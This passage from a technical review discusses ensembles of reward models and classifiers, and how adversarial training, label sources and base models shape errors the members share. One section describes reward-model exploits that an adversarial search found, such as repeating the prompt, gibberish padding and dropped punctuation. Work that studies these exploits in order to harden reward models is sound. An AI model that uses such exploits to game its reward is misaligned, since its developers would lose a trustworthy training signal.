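Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including ones from an earlier study, but not ordinary ones. On 12 further datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. Most of the loss in the table comes from keeping only the successful attacks. Training on a random selection of attempts, successful or not, gave nearly all of the benefit on hard questions and did much less harm elsewhere. Successful attacks are probably unrepresentative of the task. For example, the adversarial questions more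 often required reasoning about numbers.

Kaushik and colleagues measured accuracy, but their results also contain some evidence of shared error. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa and BERT had learned from the same 23,100 ordinary questions. RoBERTa answered 28.6% of the random selection exactly right, but only 7.3% of the questions that had fooled BERT. Most of the questions workers had used to fool BERT therefore defeated RoBERTa too. Some of this overlap may come from questions that were very hard or were labelled with a wrong answer. The researchers did not report how often the two models failed together after adversarial training, which would have shown whether their shared error had fallen.

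### Reward models that search for each other's errors

More recent methods use a language model to do the search. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They treated this disagreement as a sign that the response was bad. Their method, Adv-RM, then pairs these adversarial responses with ordinary ones, marks the ordinary ones as better without human labeling, and adds the pairs to the target's training data.

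The search found weaknesses in three of the leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges compared these responses with ordinary ones and agreed that the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly in 79 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

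Two rounds of about 1,000 adversarial pairs each were enough to stop the attack from working. Language models could then train against the improved reward model for two to three times as many steps before their responses got worse. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. More than about 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered performance, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

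For an ensemble, however, Adv-RM mostly removes the wrong part of the error. The search maximises R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the two models' scores and λ is between 8 and 12. If we write each score as true quality plus shared and individual error, as before, this becomes

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = (1-\lambda)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

With λ = 10, the first term is −9(q + c). A response that both reward models overrate by 1 point loses 9 points in the search, so the search avoids shared overrating and mainly finds errors specific to one model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss bad responses that all reward models rate highly. They also found that attacks transferred weakly from one of the three reward models and not at all between the other two. This is a rare measurement of how much reward models' failures overlap, but the search had selected for failures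 that at least one other model did not share.

Suppose an ensemble has five members, the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, and adversarial training halves every member's individual variance. The ensemble becomes slightly more accurate, with the variance of its error falling from 1.2 to 1.1. But expected disagreement halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, and error correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so the members agree much more closely about answers that they all overrate.

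Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between their two reward models predicts quality. The models differed only in their random seeds, so they shared the same labels. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Disagreement exposed the gibberish that the search produced but was almost useless for judging normal answers.

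Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained to write the kind of response that annotators prefer. At each step, REFORM looks at the language model's most likely next words and chooses the one that lowers the reward model's score. The resulting responses should be good, but the reward model underrates them. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preference labels and chooses the words that raise the score.

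Pathmanathan and Huang added the successful cases to two datasets about helpfulness and safety, then tested whether padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings could mislead the reward model. On average, accuracy fell less than with ordinary training or RRM. They tested two base models, but they too reported accuracy rather than shared failures.

REFORM doesn't depend on disagreement, so in principle it can find errors that a whole ensemble shares. But its standard for a good response comes from the original preference labels. If annotators liked padded answers, the language model writes padded answers as good examples, and the new training pairs repeat the annotators' preference. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the generated responses were of the intended kind, and suggest that people could relabel them.

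### Who labels what the search finds

A search can correct only the mistakes that its judge detects. For one reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for Llama 405B. The language models had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order, so their test was somewhat stricter. Even so, a developer relying on Llama 405B would have missed most of the failures that people noticed.

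Human judges have the same limitation if they come from the pool that supplied the original labels. Suppose a reward model chooses the worse response in 30% of pairs, its annotators do so in 15%, and both do so in 10%.

| | Annotators right | Annotators wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 65%: no disagreement | 5%: counts as a model failure and gets a wrong label |
| Reward model wrong | 20%: counts as a model failure and gets a correct label | 10%: no disagreement |

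If the search covers all these pairs and the model learns every new label, its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and its only remaining mistakes are the annotators' own. If every member of an ensemble is trained this way, they will agree on every pair and be wrong together on 15% of them. This case is extreme, but it shows how adversarial training can improve accuracy while making agreement useless for detecting errors.

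Having experts label the apparent failures would prevent the 5% of wrong corrections but would not fix the 10% on which the model and the annotators make the same mistake.

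## Training each model on a different source of labels

If one pool of labelers labels all the data, every member of an ensemble learns that pool's mistakes, even after a thorough search for failures. If each member has its own source of labels, the members still learn mistakes, but different ones, so comparing the members can reveal them.

### Ways to assign the labels

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits Hansen and Salamon with proposing in 1990 that each network be trained on a different subset of the data. With human labels, a developer can also choose who labelled each subset.

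| Design | What each member learns from | What makes the members' errors differ |
|---|---|---|
| One member per annotator | One person's labels | Personal habits |
| One member per pool | The labels of one pool, or of a group of annotators who tend to agree | Recruitment, instructions and tools, or shared habits |
| One member per kind of source | Labels from crowdworkers, experts or an AI model | Expertise and ways of judging |
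| Random mixing | For each item, one label drawn at random from everyone's | Chance |

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that training one model per annotator can take prohibitively long, since a pool of 200 people would need 200 models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains models on clusters of annotators. Clustering by agreement suits an ensemble because people who make the same mistake tend to end up in the same cluster and so pass it to only one model. However, a mistake that all the annotators make still reaches every model.

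### What pooling gains and what it hides

Suppose five pools judge responses like those in the padded-answer example, and all value a correct answer at 1 point. Three pools also give, in effect, 1 point per 100 words, and the other two give 0.1. If a developer merges the labels and trains five models on all of them, each model learns roughly the average, 0.64 points per 100 words. All five then give the padded wrong answer about 1.41 points and the short right one about 1.13.

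If each model learns from one pool of labels instead of the merged set, the average scores are the same, so the ensemble still prefers the wrong answer. But two of the five models now give the wrong answer only 0.22 points and the right answer 1.02. The models trained on merged labels all agreed on the wrong answer, whereas this 3–2 split is a reason to check it.

The drawback of this visibility is that each model trains on fewer labels. Suppose the error from each label source has a variance of 0.3 and is independent of the other sources' errors. Suppose also that a model's individual error has a variance of 0.2 when it trains on the full budget of labels, and 0.5 when it trains on a fifth of them.

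| Design for five models | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement | Error variance that the disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from one source | 0.3 + 0.2/5 = 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Five sources, merged | 0.3/5 + 0.2/5 = 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Five sources, one per model | (0.3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The last column is the expected disagreement divided by four, which is the correct error variance for five members that share no error.

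Separate sources cut the ensemble's error variance by more than half compared with a single source, even though each model is much noisier. They would do worse than a single source only if the individual variance rose above 1.4, seven times its original value. Splitting one source's labels among the models raises the ensemble's error variance from 0.34 to 0.40, because the source's error stays in every model and the individual errors grow.

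Merging the labels from five sources gives the most accurate ensemble, because it averages out the sources' errors without leaving any model short of labels. But disagreement between models trained on the merged labels suggests an error variance of 0.04, when the true figure is 0.10. With one source per model, the estimate matches the true variance. A developer who can train an extra model could train it on the merged labels to supply the answers, and use the single-source models to decide which answers need checking.

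The calculation depends on the sources being independent. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the separate models' error variance is 0.28 instead of 0.16. At a correlation of 0.75, the variance is 0.34, and the split is no better than a single source with the same budget.

### Random and per-annotator labels compared

Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, compared random mixing with one member per annotator on four sets of posts and chatbot conversations labelled for abuse, hate speech, misogyny or offensiveness. They fine-tuned language models on the assigned labels, then froze them. A second training stage set how many members to keep and how to weight them. It rewarded accuracy and a good fit to the annotators' labels, and could also reward either more or less disagreement, whichever worked better on validation data.

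The table gives two of their three measures of fit. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. Cross-entropy compares the same shares but penalises confident errors much more heavily. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | Annotators | Cross-entropy: random | Cross-entropy: per annotator | Manhattan distance: random | Manhattan distance: per annotator |
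|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS | 3 | 0.572 | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| HS-Brexit | 6 | 0.344 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.237 |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 0.215 | 0.299 | 0.185 | 0.155 |
| MD-Agreement | 670 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.365 | 0.403 |

Random mixing had the lower cross-entropy on all four datasets. Per-annotator training had the lower Manhattan distance on the two datasets with six and eight annotators, where each person had supplied enough labels for a model to learn a stable point of view. In MD-Agreement, 670 people labelled 6,592 training items, and each item received five labels, so each person supplied only about 49 on average. ArMIS had too few annotators, which limited the per-annotator ensemble to three members, while the random design could use up to ten.

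The variance calculation helps explain why random mixing did well. A model trained on labels from randomly chosen annotators learns the average annotator, and so does every other member. Random mixing is therefore close to merging the labels. It fits the annotators well as a group, but the members share whatever error the group makes.

Cui and colleagues did not measure that error. They scored every ensemble against the annotators who had supplied the training labels, so a mistake all the annotators shared counted as a correct answer. Since their method can also adjust disagreement directly, the disagreement that remains isn't independent evidence that an answer is wrong. The experiment shows that small personal datasets make poor training sets, but not which design makes agreement more trustworthy.

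An earlier comparison suggests that models trained on randomly mixed labels can also do worse than a single model. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, fine-tuned one copy of BERT for each of the eight ConvAbuse annotators. Together, the copies had a lower cross-entropy (0.678) than one model trained on the share of annotators who chose each label (0.983). On a set of tweets with five anonymous labels each, the ensemble did worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.972 compared with 0.764 for the single model.

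Five randomly chosen members of a 20-person panel labelled each tweet, and the dataset did not record who they were. Each model in the ensemble therefore learned from a changing mixture of people. Xu and colleagues give this mixing as a reason for the ensemble's poor result, but the two datasets also differed in size and task. A developer should at least store the annotator's identity with every label, because it can't be recovered from merged data.

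### Five degrees of difference in image models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the fullest early measurement of how training affects shared error in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They trained or collected 82 models that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it to one of five degrees: a new random seed, new settings, a new architecture, a new training objective, or a new dataset. The main comparison used only models with 74 to 78% accuracy, so differences in accuracy could not explain much of the result.

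Error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, rose from 8.5% with a new seed to 23.0% with the most different model. The table shows one model for each degree of difference except the last, which has several. The correlations and the shares of images that both models miss are calculated from the published accuracies and error inconsistencies.

| Partner for ResNet-50 | What changed | Error inconsistency | Both wrong | Error correlation (phi) | Accuracy of the pair |
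|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random seed | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 with more dropout | One training setting | 9.1% | 19.5% | 0.75 | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Larger labelled dataset and architecture | 12.5% | 16.6% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S | Web captions, new objective | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
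| CLIP-L without ImageNet labels | Web captions, new objective | 21.4% | 12.8% | 0.40 | 83.2% |
| ALIGN without ImageNet labels | Web captions, new objective | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, yet together they reached 83.4%. The share of images that both missed fell by about a third compared with a new seed, so the drop in correlation was not just added noise. That share was still about twice the 5.8% that two independent models with these accuracies would both miss. The researchers' counts of these shared misses are lower than the table implies but also fall, from 7,154 with a new seed to 5,192 with a CLIP model.

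The pairs also gained because each model tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. CLIP-S was better at human-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural subjects. This helps only if the models' confidence is comparable, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues calibrated each model before averaging.

The results for CLIP and ALIGN do not isolate the effect of the label source, because these models learned to match images with text from the web, which changed their data, supervision and training objective together. The effect was smaller when less of the training changed. ViT-S/16 learned from a much larger set of labelled images, but its error inconsistency with ResNet-50 was lower than the 14.7% for a similar network trained only on ImageNet.

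The larger CLIP network and ALIGN each appear twice in the results, once classifying images without having seen any ImageNet labels and once with a final layer trained on them. With that layer, the correlation between their errors and those of ResNet-50 rises from 0.37 to 0.48 for ALIGN and from 0.40 to 0.50 for CLIP. Learning from the same labels as ResNet-50 thus seems to lead to some of the same errors. But the final layer also raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points, so the number of images that each network and ResNet-50 both got wrong fell slightly.

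ImageNet's labels also determine which answers count as correct. ResNet-50 had learned the dataset's conventions, such as where one category ends and a similar one begins, but the models trained only on captions had not. Some of the caption-trained models' apparent errors may therefore be differences in convention.

Two other results are relevant to small datasets. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of networks trained on random subsets of one dataset did no better than a single network trained on all of it, as the calculation for splitting one source would suggest. But a weak model trained on a different source can help. Adding a CLIP model with only 63.3% accuracy to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

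There seems to be no direct replication, but later studies examine parts of the question. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that even the least similar pairs of architectures shared far more errors than expected by chance. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained networks to form dissimilar internal representations without changing the data, which lowered the overlap in their errors only slightly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) supports the claim in its title with a comparison of 64 image models. It measures similarity between representations, not errors, but it adds to the suspicion that the training objective accounted for some of the gain from CLIP and ALIGN.

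Varying the fine-tuning data may help an ensemble less when its members all start from one pretrained model and get most of their ability from that shared pretraining. Across many models, agreement between pairs on unfamiliar data often rises and falls with accuracy, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy without labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that this worked for fine-tuned CLIP models only when they differed in their random initialisation, whereas any of the tested sources of difference was enough for networks trained from scratch.

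### How far human and machine errors differ

People and image models learn from very different material, so their errors might overlap less than those of two people or two models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using 1,200 photographs, each distorted at four levels. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people and compared them with the output of five neural networks. Their statistical model gives every person and network a hidden score for each label and estimates how strongly the scores correlate.

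The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations are between hidden scores, so they can't be compared directly with phi. Two people were about as similar to each other as two networks were, so adding people gave no more independence than adding networks.

According to the model, combining two equally good classifiers strengthens the evidence for the right label by a factor of

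$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.7, a second person adds 8% to the strength of the evidence. With ρ at 0.4, a network adds 20%. The partners have to be similarly accurate, however. Using the version of the formula for unequal partners, a person and a network beat two people only if the network's own evidence is at least 79% as strong as the person's.

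In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models that handle both images and text judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. Across 999 images, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. If the judges are equally accurate, a person and a model with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, while two models with a correlation of 0.75 are equivalent to about 1.1. The lower correlation between people and models may come partly from careless human answers rather than from seeing the images differently.

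Combining human and model labels can improve the labels as well as the final answers. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that He et al. combined crowdworkers' labels with GPT-4's and got more accurate labels than either source gave alone. For an ensemble, though, merging the two sources into one training set would hide where they disagree.

### Classifiers trained on human and AI labels

A classifier trained on human labels is still a machine, so it may differ less from other models than people do. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, provide the closest test of this. They trained the same four language models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels that crowdworkers, GPT-5.2 or the open-weight model Qwen3.5 gave to the same 3,800 comments. Each source judged whether a comment referred to immigrants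 or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively.

The resulting classifiers performed similarly well, which is when mixing sources helps most. Macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, ranged from 0.725 to 0.740 for classifiers trained on human labels, from 0.724 to 0.760 for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and from 0.692 to 0.724 for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

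AI labels also make it much cheaper to add a source. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for about $4 and nearly 26,000 comments for $28. A developer could therefore train one model on all the human labels and another on the much larger AI-labelled dataset for about 9% more than the human labels cost alone. In the variance calculation, neither model's individual error would then have to rise.

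The pattern of errors differed by label source. Classifiers trained on the human labels made about 2.1 false alarms for every missed case. With the larger AI-labelled datasets, the ratio was about the same for GPT-5.2's labels but 3.2 for those from Qwen3.5, which more often mistook metaphors for hostility. GPT-5.2's labels also depended on its instructions. When it gave one overall verdict instead of answering the two questions, it flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 29 percentage points more often than people did. When it answered the two questions, the gap was under 1 point.

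Changing the model or prompt did not remove the bias on comments about border control. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, each tried in two versions, flagged these comments 45 to 63 points more often than people did. There were too few of these comments to affect overall accuracy much, but if each member of an ensemble were trained on a different AI model's labels, all the members could make the same mistake across the topic. A member trained on human labels would be more likely to disagree. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) likewise found only modest gains from combining AI annotators from different model families, and even smaller gains from combining different sizes within one family or making a model's answers more random.

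Differences in confidence could undo part of the benefit of using different label sources. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11 to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. If a developer averages the models' probabilities without calibrating them first, the models trained on AI labels can outweigh a correct model trained on human labels.

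Hakimi and colleagues did not report how often the classifiers failed on the same comments, though all the classifiers answered the same test questions. Counting shared failures would require better test labels than theirs, because the same crowdworkers supplied both the human training labels and the test labels. An expert who checked 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

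The researchers describe a few comments that classifiers consistently got wrong, whichever of the three sources they were trained on. One combined a familiar saying about taking people as they are with an emoji that signalled sarcasm and the word *Leitkultur*, which implies that immigrants should adopt German culture. The writer could have been mocking either the demand for assimilation or the call for tolerance. The researchers regard such comments as ambiguous, yet all three classifiers gave this one the same label, which differed from the test label. Their confidences were 88%, 94% and 92%.

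## Reward models trained on separate preference datasets

A developer who wants separate label sources for reward models may not need to hire annotators. Several large preference datasets are public, and the developer could fine-tune each reward model on a different one. How far this reduces shared error depends on how different the datasets are and whether the reward models share a base model.

### Crossing base models with datasets

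Researchers could separate the effects of the base model and the dataset by training reward models on every combination of several base models and several datasets, at least twice each with different random seeds. They would test all the reward models on the same gold-labelled responses. Three base models, three datasets and two seeds give 18 reward models, or 153 pairs. The researchers would then compare the error correlation of pairs that share the base model, the dataset, both or neither.

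The table shows what they might find if the error in each reward model's scores has a variance of 1, with 0.2 common to all reward models, 0.2 from the base model, 0.3 from the dataset and 0.3 from the individual training run.

| What the two reward models share | Number of pairs | Error correlation | Effective number for five such members | Correlation measured with noisy gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
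| Base model and dataset | 9 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| Dataset only | 36 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| Base model only | 36 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 72 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.36 |

Sharing a dataset adds 0.3 to the correlation here, whether or not the two models also share a base model. In a real experiment, the increase could depend on whether they share a base. A larger increase for models with the same base would mean that different base models learn partly different things from the same labels.

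The last column allows for random errors in the gold labels. Afrin and Shihab showed that such errors look like an error that all members share. Here these errors add 0.25 to the covariance of every pair, so the differences in covariance between the rows stay the same. Imperfect gold labels can therefore still show the effect of sharing a dataset. This works only if the gold labels' errors are unrelated to the reward models' errors, which is unlikely when one AI judge supplied both the gold labels and the labels in one of the datasets.

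A short search found no published study that reports these four correlations. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining but kept the labels the same, and the image models with the most independent errors differed in data, supervision and objective at once. The closest studies cross base models with preference datasets, but they measure accuracy or word preferences instead of shared error.

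### Accuracy by base model and dataset

The closest match is an experiment in *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). They trained 120 reward models from several base models, using the Skywork preference dataset, the preference data for Tulu, or both. Tulu is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama. In most of their test, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

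The table shows the best reward model for each combination of three base models and two datasets. "On topic" measures how often the reward model picks the response that answers the user's question.

| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Mathematics | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9% | 60.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 63.9% | 76.2% |
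| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 66.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1% | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6% | 71.6% | 83.4% |

The dataset affected accuracy on factuality more than the base model did. Training on Skywork instead of Tulu data lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 12.9 points for each of the five small base models in the experiment, while models trained on the same data differed by at most 6.3 points.

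In mathematics, how much the base model matters seems to depend on the preference data. Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model matters overwhelmingly, and the Skywork results fit that conclusion, ranging from 57.9% to 71.6% across the five base models. But with the Tulu data, all five scored between 61.7% and 64.5%, a spread no larger than the sampling error on 183 questions. A crossed experiment can detect this kind of interaction.

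GPT-4o labelled which responses in the factuality test were accurate, and the researchers kept only the questions on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed. GPT-4o had also labelled all 270,000 pairs in the Tulu data, so reward models trained on that data may have done better on the test partly because they had learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns, including any mistakes that Claude shares.

None of these figures shows how often two reward models fail on the same question. On factuality, the Llama model trained on the Tulu data missed 24.6% of questions and the one trained on Skywork missed 37.5%. The share of questions that both missed could be anywhere from 0% to 24.6%, so the correlation between their errors could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.74. All the reward models answered the same questions, so anyone with their individual answers could calculate the actual correlation. Because each question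 has four responses, they could also count how often two models pick the same wrong one.

Developers also have a reason to combine the datasets. For every small base model, training on both gave the highest average score, 1.5 to 8.8 points above training on the better single dataset. A developer who wants each member to be as accurate as possible will therefore train every member on both datasets, and every member will learn the biases of both.

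### "Love" and "Freedom"

If the base model introduces biases, separate datasets may not remove them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such biases by having reward models score one-word answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

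The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. It used two lists of words from psychology, one about individual achievement ("success", "ability") and one about relationships ("friends", "family"). In versions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. In versions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For the Llama-based models, they included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

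The base models had these leanings before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models assign to each word, and in all 21 pairings Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". The pretrained versions of two of these chat models showed the same split between achievement and relationship words.

To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either Skywork, which has about 77,000 pairs, or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a dataset they say does not overlap with Skywork. On Skywork, the gap between the two base models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, but it did not close.

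The choice of dataset had little effect on the gap, but the amount of data mattered. It took about 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap substantially. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, favoured relationship words even more than Gemma did, and even that much data did not close its gap with the other two. The researchers also examined two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and found a striking gap between them. However, their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

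These results are rankings of words, and no gold label exists for the greatest thing in the world, so neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Disagreement between a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on this question therefore isn't evidence that either is wrong. Two reward models with the same base could both rank "Freedom" highly and still make quite different mistakes in arithmetic. The experiment does show that labels don't fully overwrite what a reward model inherits, which makes shared errors from a common base plausible. But it used small models and trained only a small set of added weights in each, so the labels may have had less influence than they would if all the weights could change.

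When the members of an ensemble have different base models but share labels, training on more of those labels makes them more alike, because the leanings they inherited from their base models fade. The extra labels improve accuracy but make the members depend more heavily on a single label source.

### What reward models inherit from a base model

Reward models also favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had each reward model rank them. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. Differences in response quality can't explain this, because all the reward models ranked the same responses. The preference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same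 data.

The training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu data favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on Skywork did, probably because the Tulu data includes responses Tulu generated. An ensemble of reward models can therefore overrate one model family's style because the reward models share a base model, their training data contains that family's responses, or both.

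Using a different base model for each member avoids the first of these causes, but it can make reward models less useful in RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the language model Tulu 8B SFT separately against each of 17 reward models. Before RLHF, the language model averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks. The table compares 14 of the reward models, leaving out three that were deliberately or unusually weak.

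| Reward model | Number tested | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model's average after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu data (some also with Skywork) | 9 | 50–69% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 66–67% | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69–73% | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested were the most accurate but helped least in RLHF. The problem seems specific to RLHF, because these models did better than the others at choosing the best of 16 responses. They tested only individual reward models, and an ensemble with mixed base models might lose less performance. Still, a developer who gives an ensemble's members different base models or datasets should check how well the finished ensemble trains a language model, as well as how often its members disagree.

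Tulu 8B and Llama 8B Instruct both started from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B. They differ only in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Two models that "share a base model" may therefore share only the pretrained weights, or the post-training as well.

Post-training makes a large difference to accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for reward models trained from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on data from HelpSteer2. The reward model built from the pretrained version scored 72.9% on the original RewardBench, while those built from versions with different post-training scored 81% to 84%. On the reasoning questions, the reward model built from Meta's assistant version scored 84.7% and the one built from Hermes scored 74.0%. Reward models with the same pretrained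 weights and the same labels must therefore have missed partly different questions.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found an even larger difference between Hermes and Llama at 70 billion parameters. Their preferences over 15 outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of three models from other developers. But Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of the questions, and its preferences correlated at no more than 0.26 with any other model's, so much of the difference could be noise. Both are also chat models rather than reward models.

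However, Kim and colleagues found that language models with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. In one extreme case, a Llama model that handles images and the related text-only Llama chose the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. How much two models share probably depends on how much training each has had since they split.

Developers who pick the best public reward models for an ensemble are likely to get several built on the same base model. Ahrabian and colleagues reported that in December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model. But when they trained reward models from 40 base models on the same data, the best alternatives of similar size beat Llama by 3 to 14%, with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 consistently ahead. The leaderboard figures are old, but developers can check the base model of each ensemble member in a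 few minutes.

### Averaging five reward models from five datasets

In an early study, *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets and averaged the models' scores. They also trained a single reward model on all five datasets: two from Anthropic, on helpful and harmless replies; two from OpenAI, on summaries and on answers based on web searches; and OASST1, from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the results for models built on Llama 2 7B.

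| Test pairs from | Reward model trained on that dataset | Average of the five | One model trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 73.1% | 61.9% | 72.1% |
| Harmless | 74.8% | 54.2% | 72.7% |
| OASST1 | 63.6% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Web answers | 67.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Summaries | 68.7% | 63.6% | 69.3% |

The ensemble averaged 58.2%, compared with 70.1% for the single model. The ensemble did no better with a larger base model, Llama 2 13B, averaging 53.4%.

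Conflicting goals explain part of this failure. When someone asks how to pick a lock, clear instructions are more helpful, but a refusal is, on some views, more harmless. A reward model trained on helpfulness preferences will often contradict harmlessness preferences. In the score formula, the members were estimating different versions of true quality q, so averaging their scores could not bring the result closer to any one version.

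Differences in scale probably made the problem worse. Zeng and colleagues averaged the raw scores, even though their spread differed between reward models. If one model's scores for good and bad responses differ by 5 points and the other four models' scores differ by 1 point, the first model can outweigh the other four combined. Afrin and Shihab's analysis assumes that developers first convert every model's scores to a common scale, using data set aside for that purpose.

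The results also do not measure shared error, because the labels for each test came from the same dataset as one reward model's training labels. When the harmlessness model disagreed with the helpfulness labels, it was scored as wrong, even if it was right by the harmlessness standard. A fair test of separate datasets needs one set of gold labels with one definition of a good response.

### What separate datasets have in common

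Two preference datasets usually differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size, and any of these could cause a difference between the resulting reward models. For example, the three datasets that Li and colleagues used for image tasks took their instructions from different sources. Their labels came from an AI model, from false details that researchers had planted in good answers, and from people who corrected the models' mistakes. If reward models trained on these three datasets made different errors, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the labels.

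Differences in dataset size can also confound the comparison. The Tulu data has more than three times as many pairs as Skywork, so reward models trained on Skywork may have less correlated errors simply because they make more random errors.

Datasets can also be less separate than their names suggest. Three examples show how much the origins matter:

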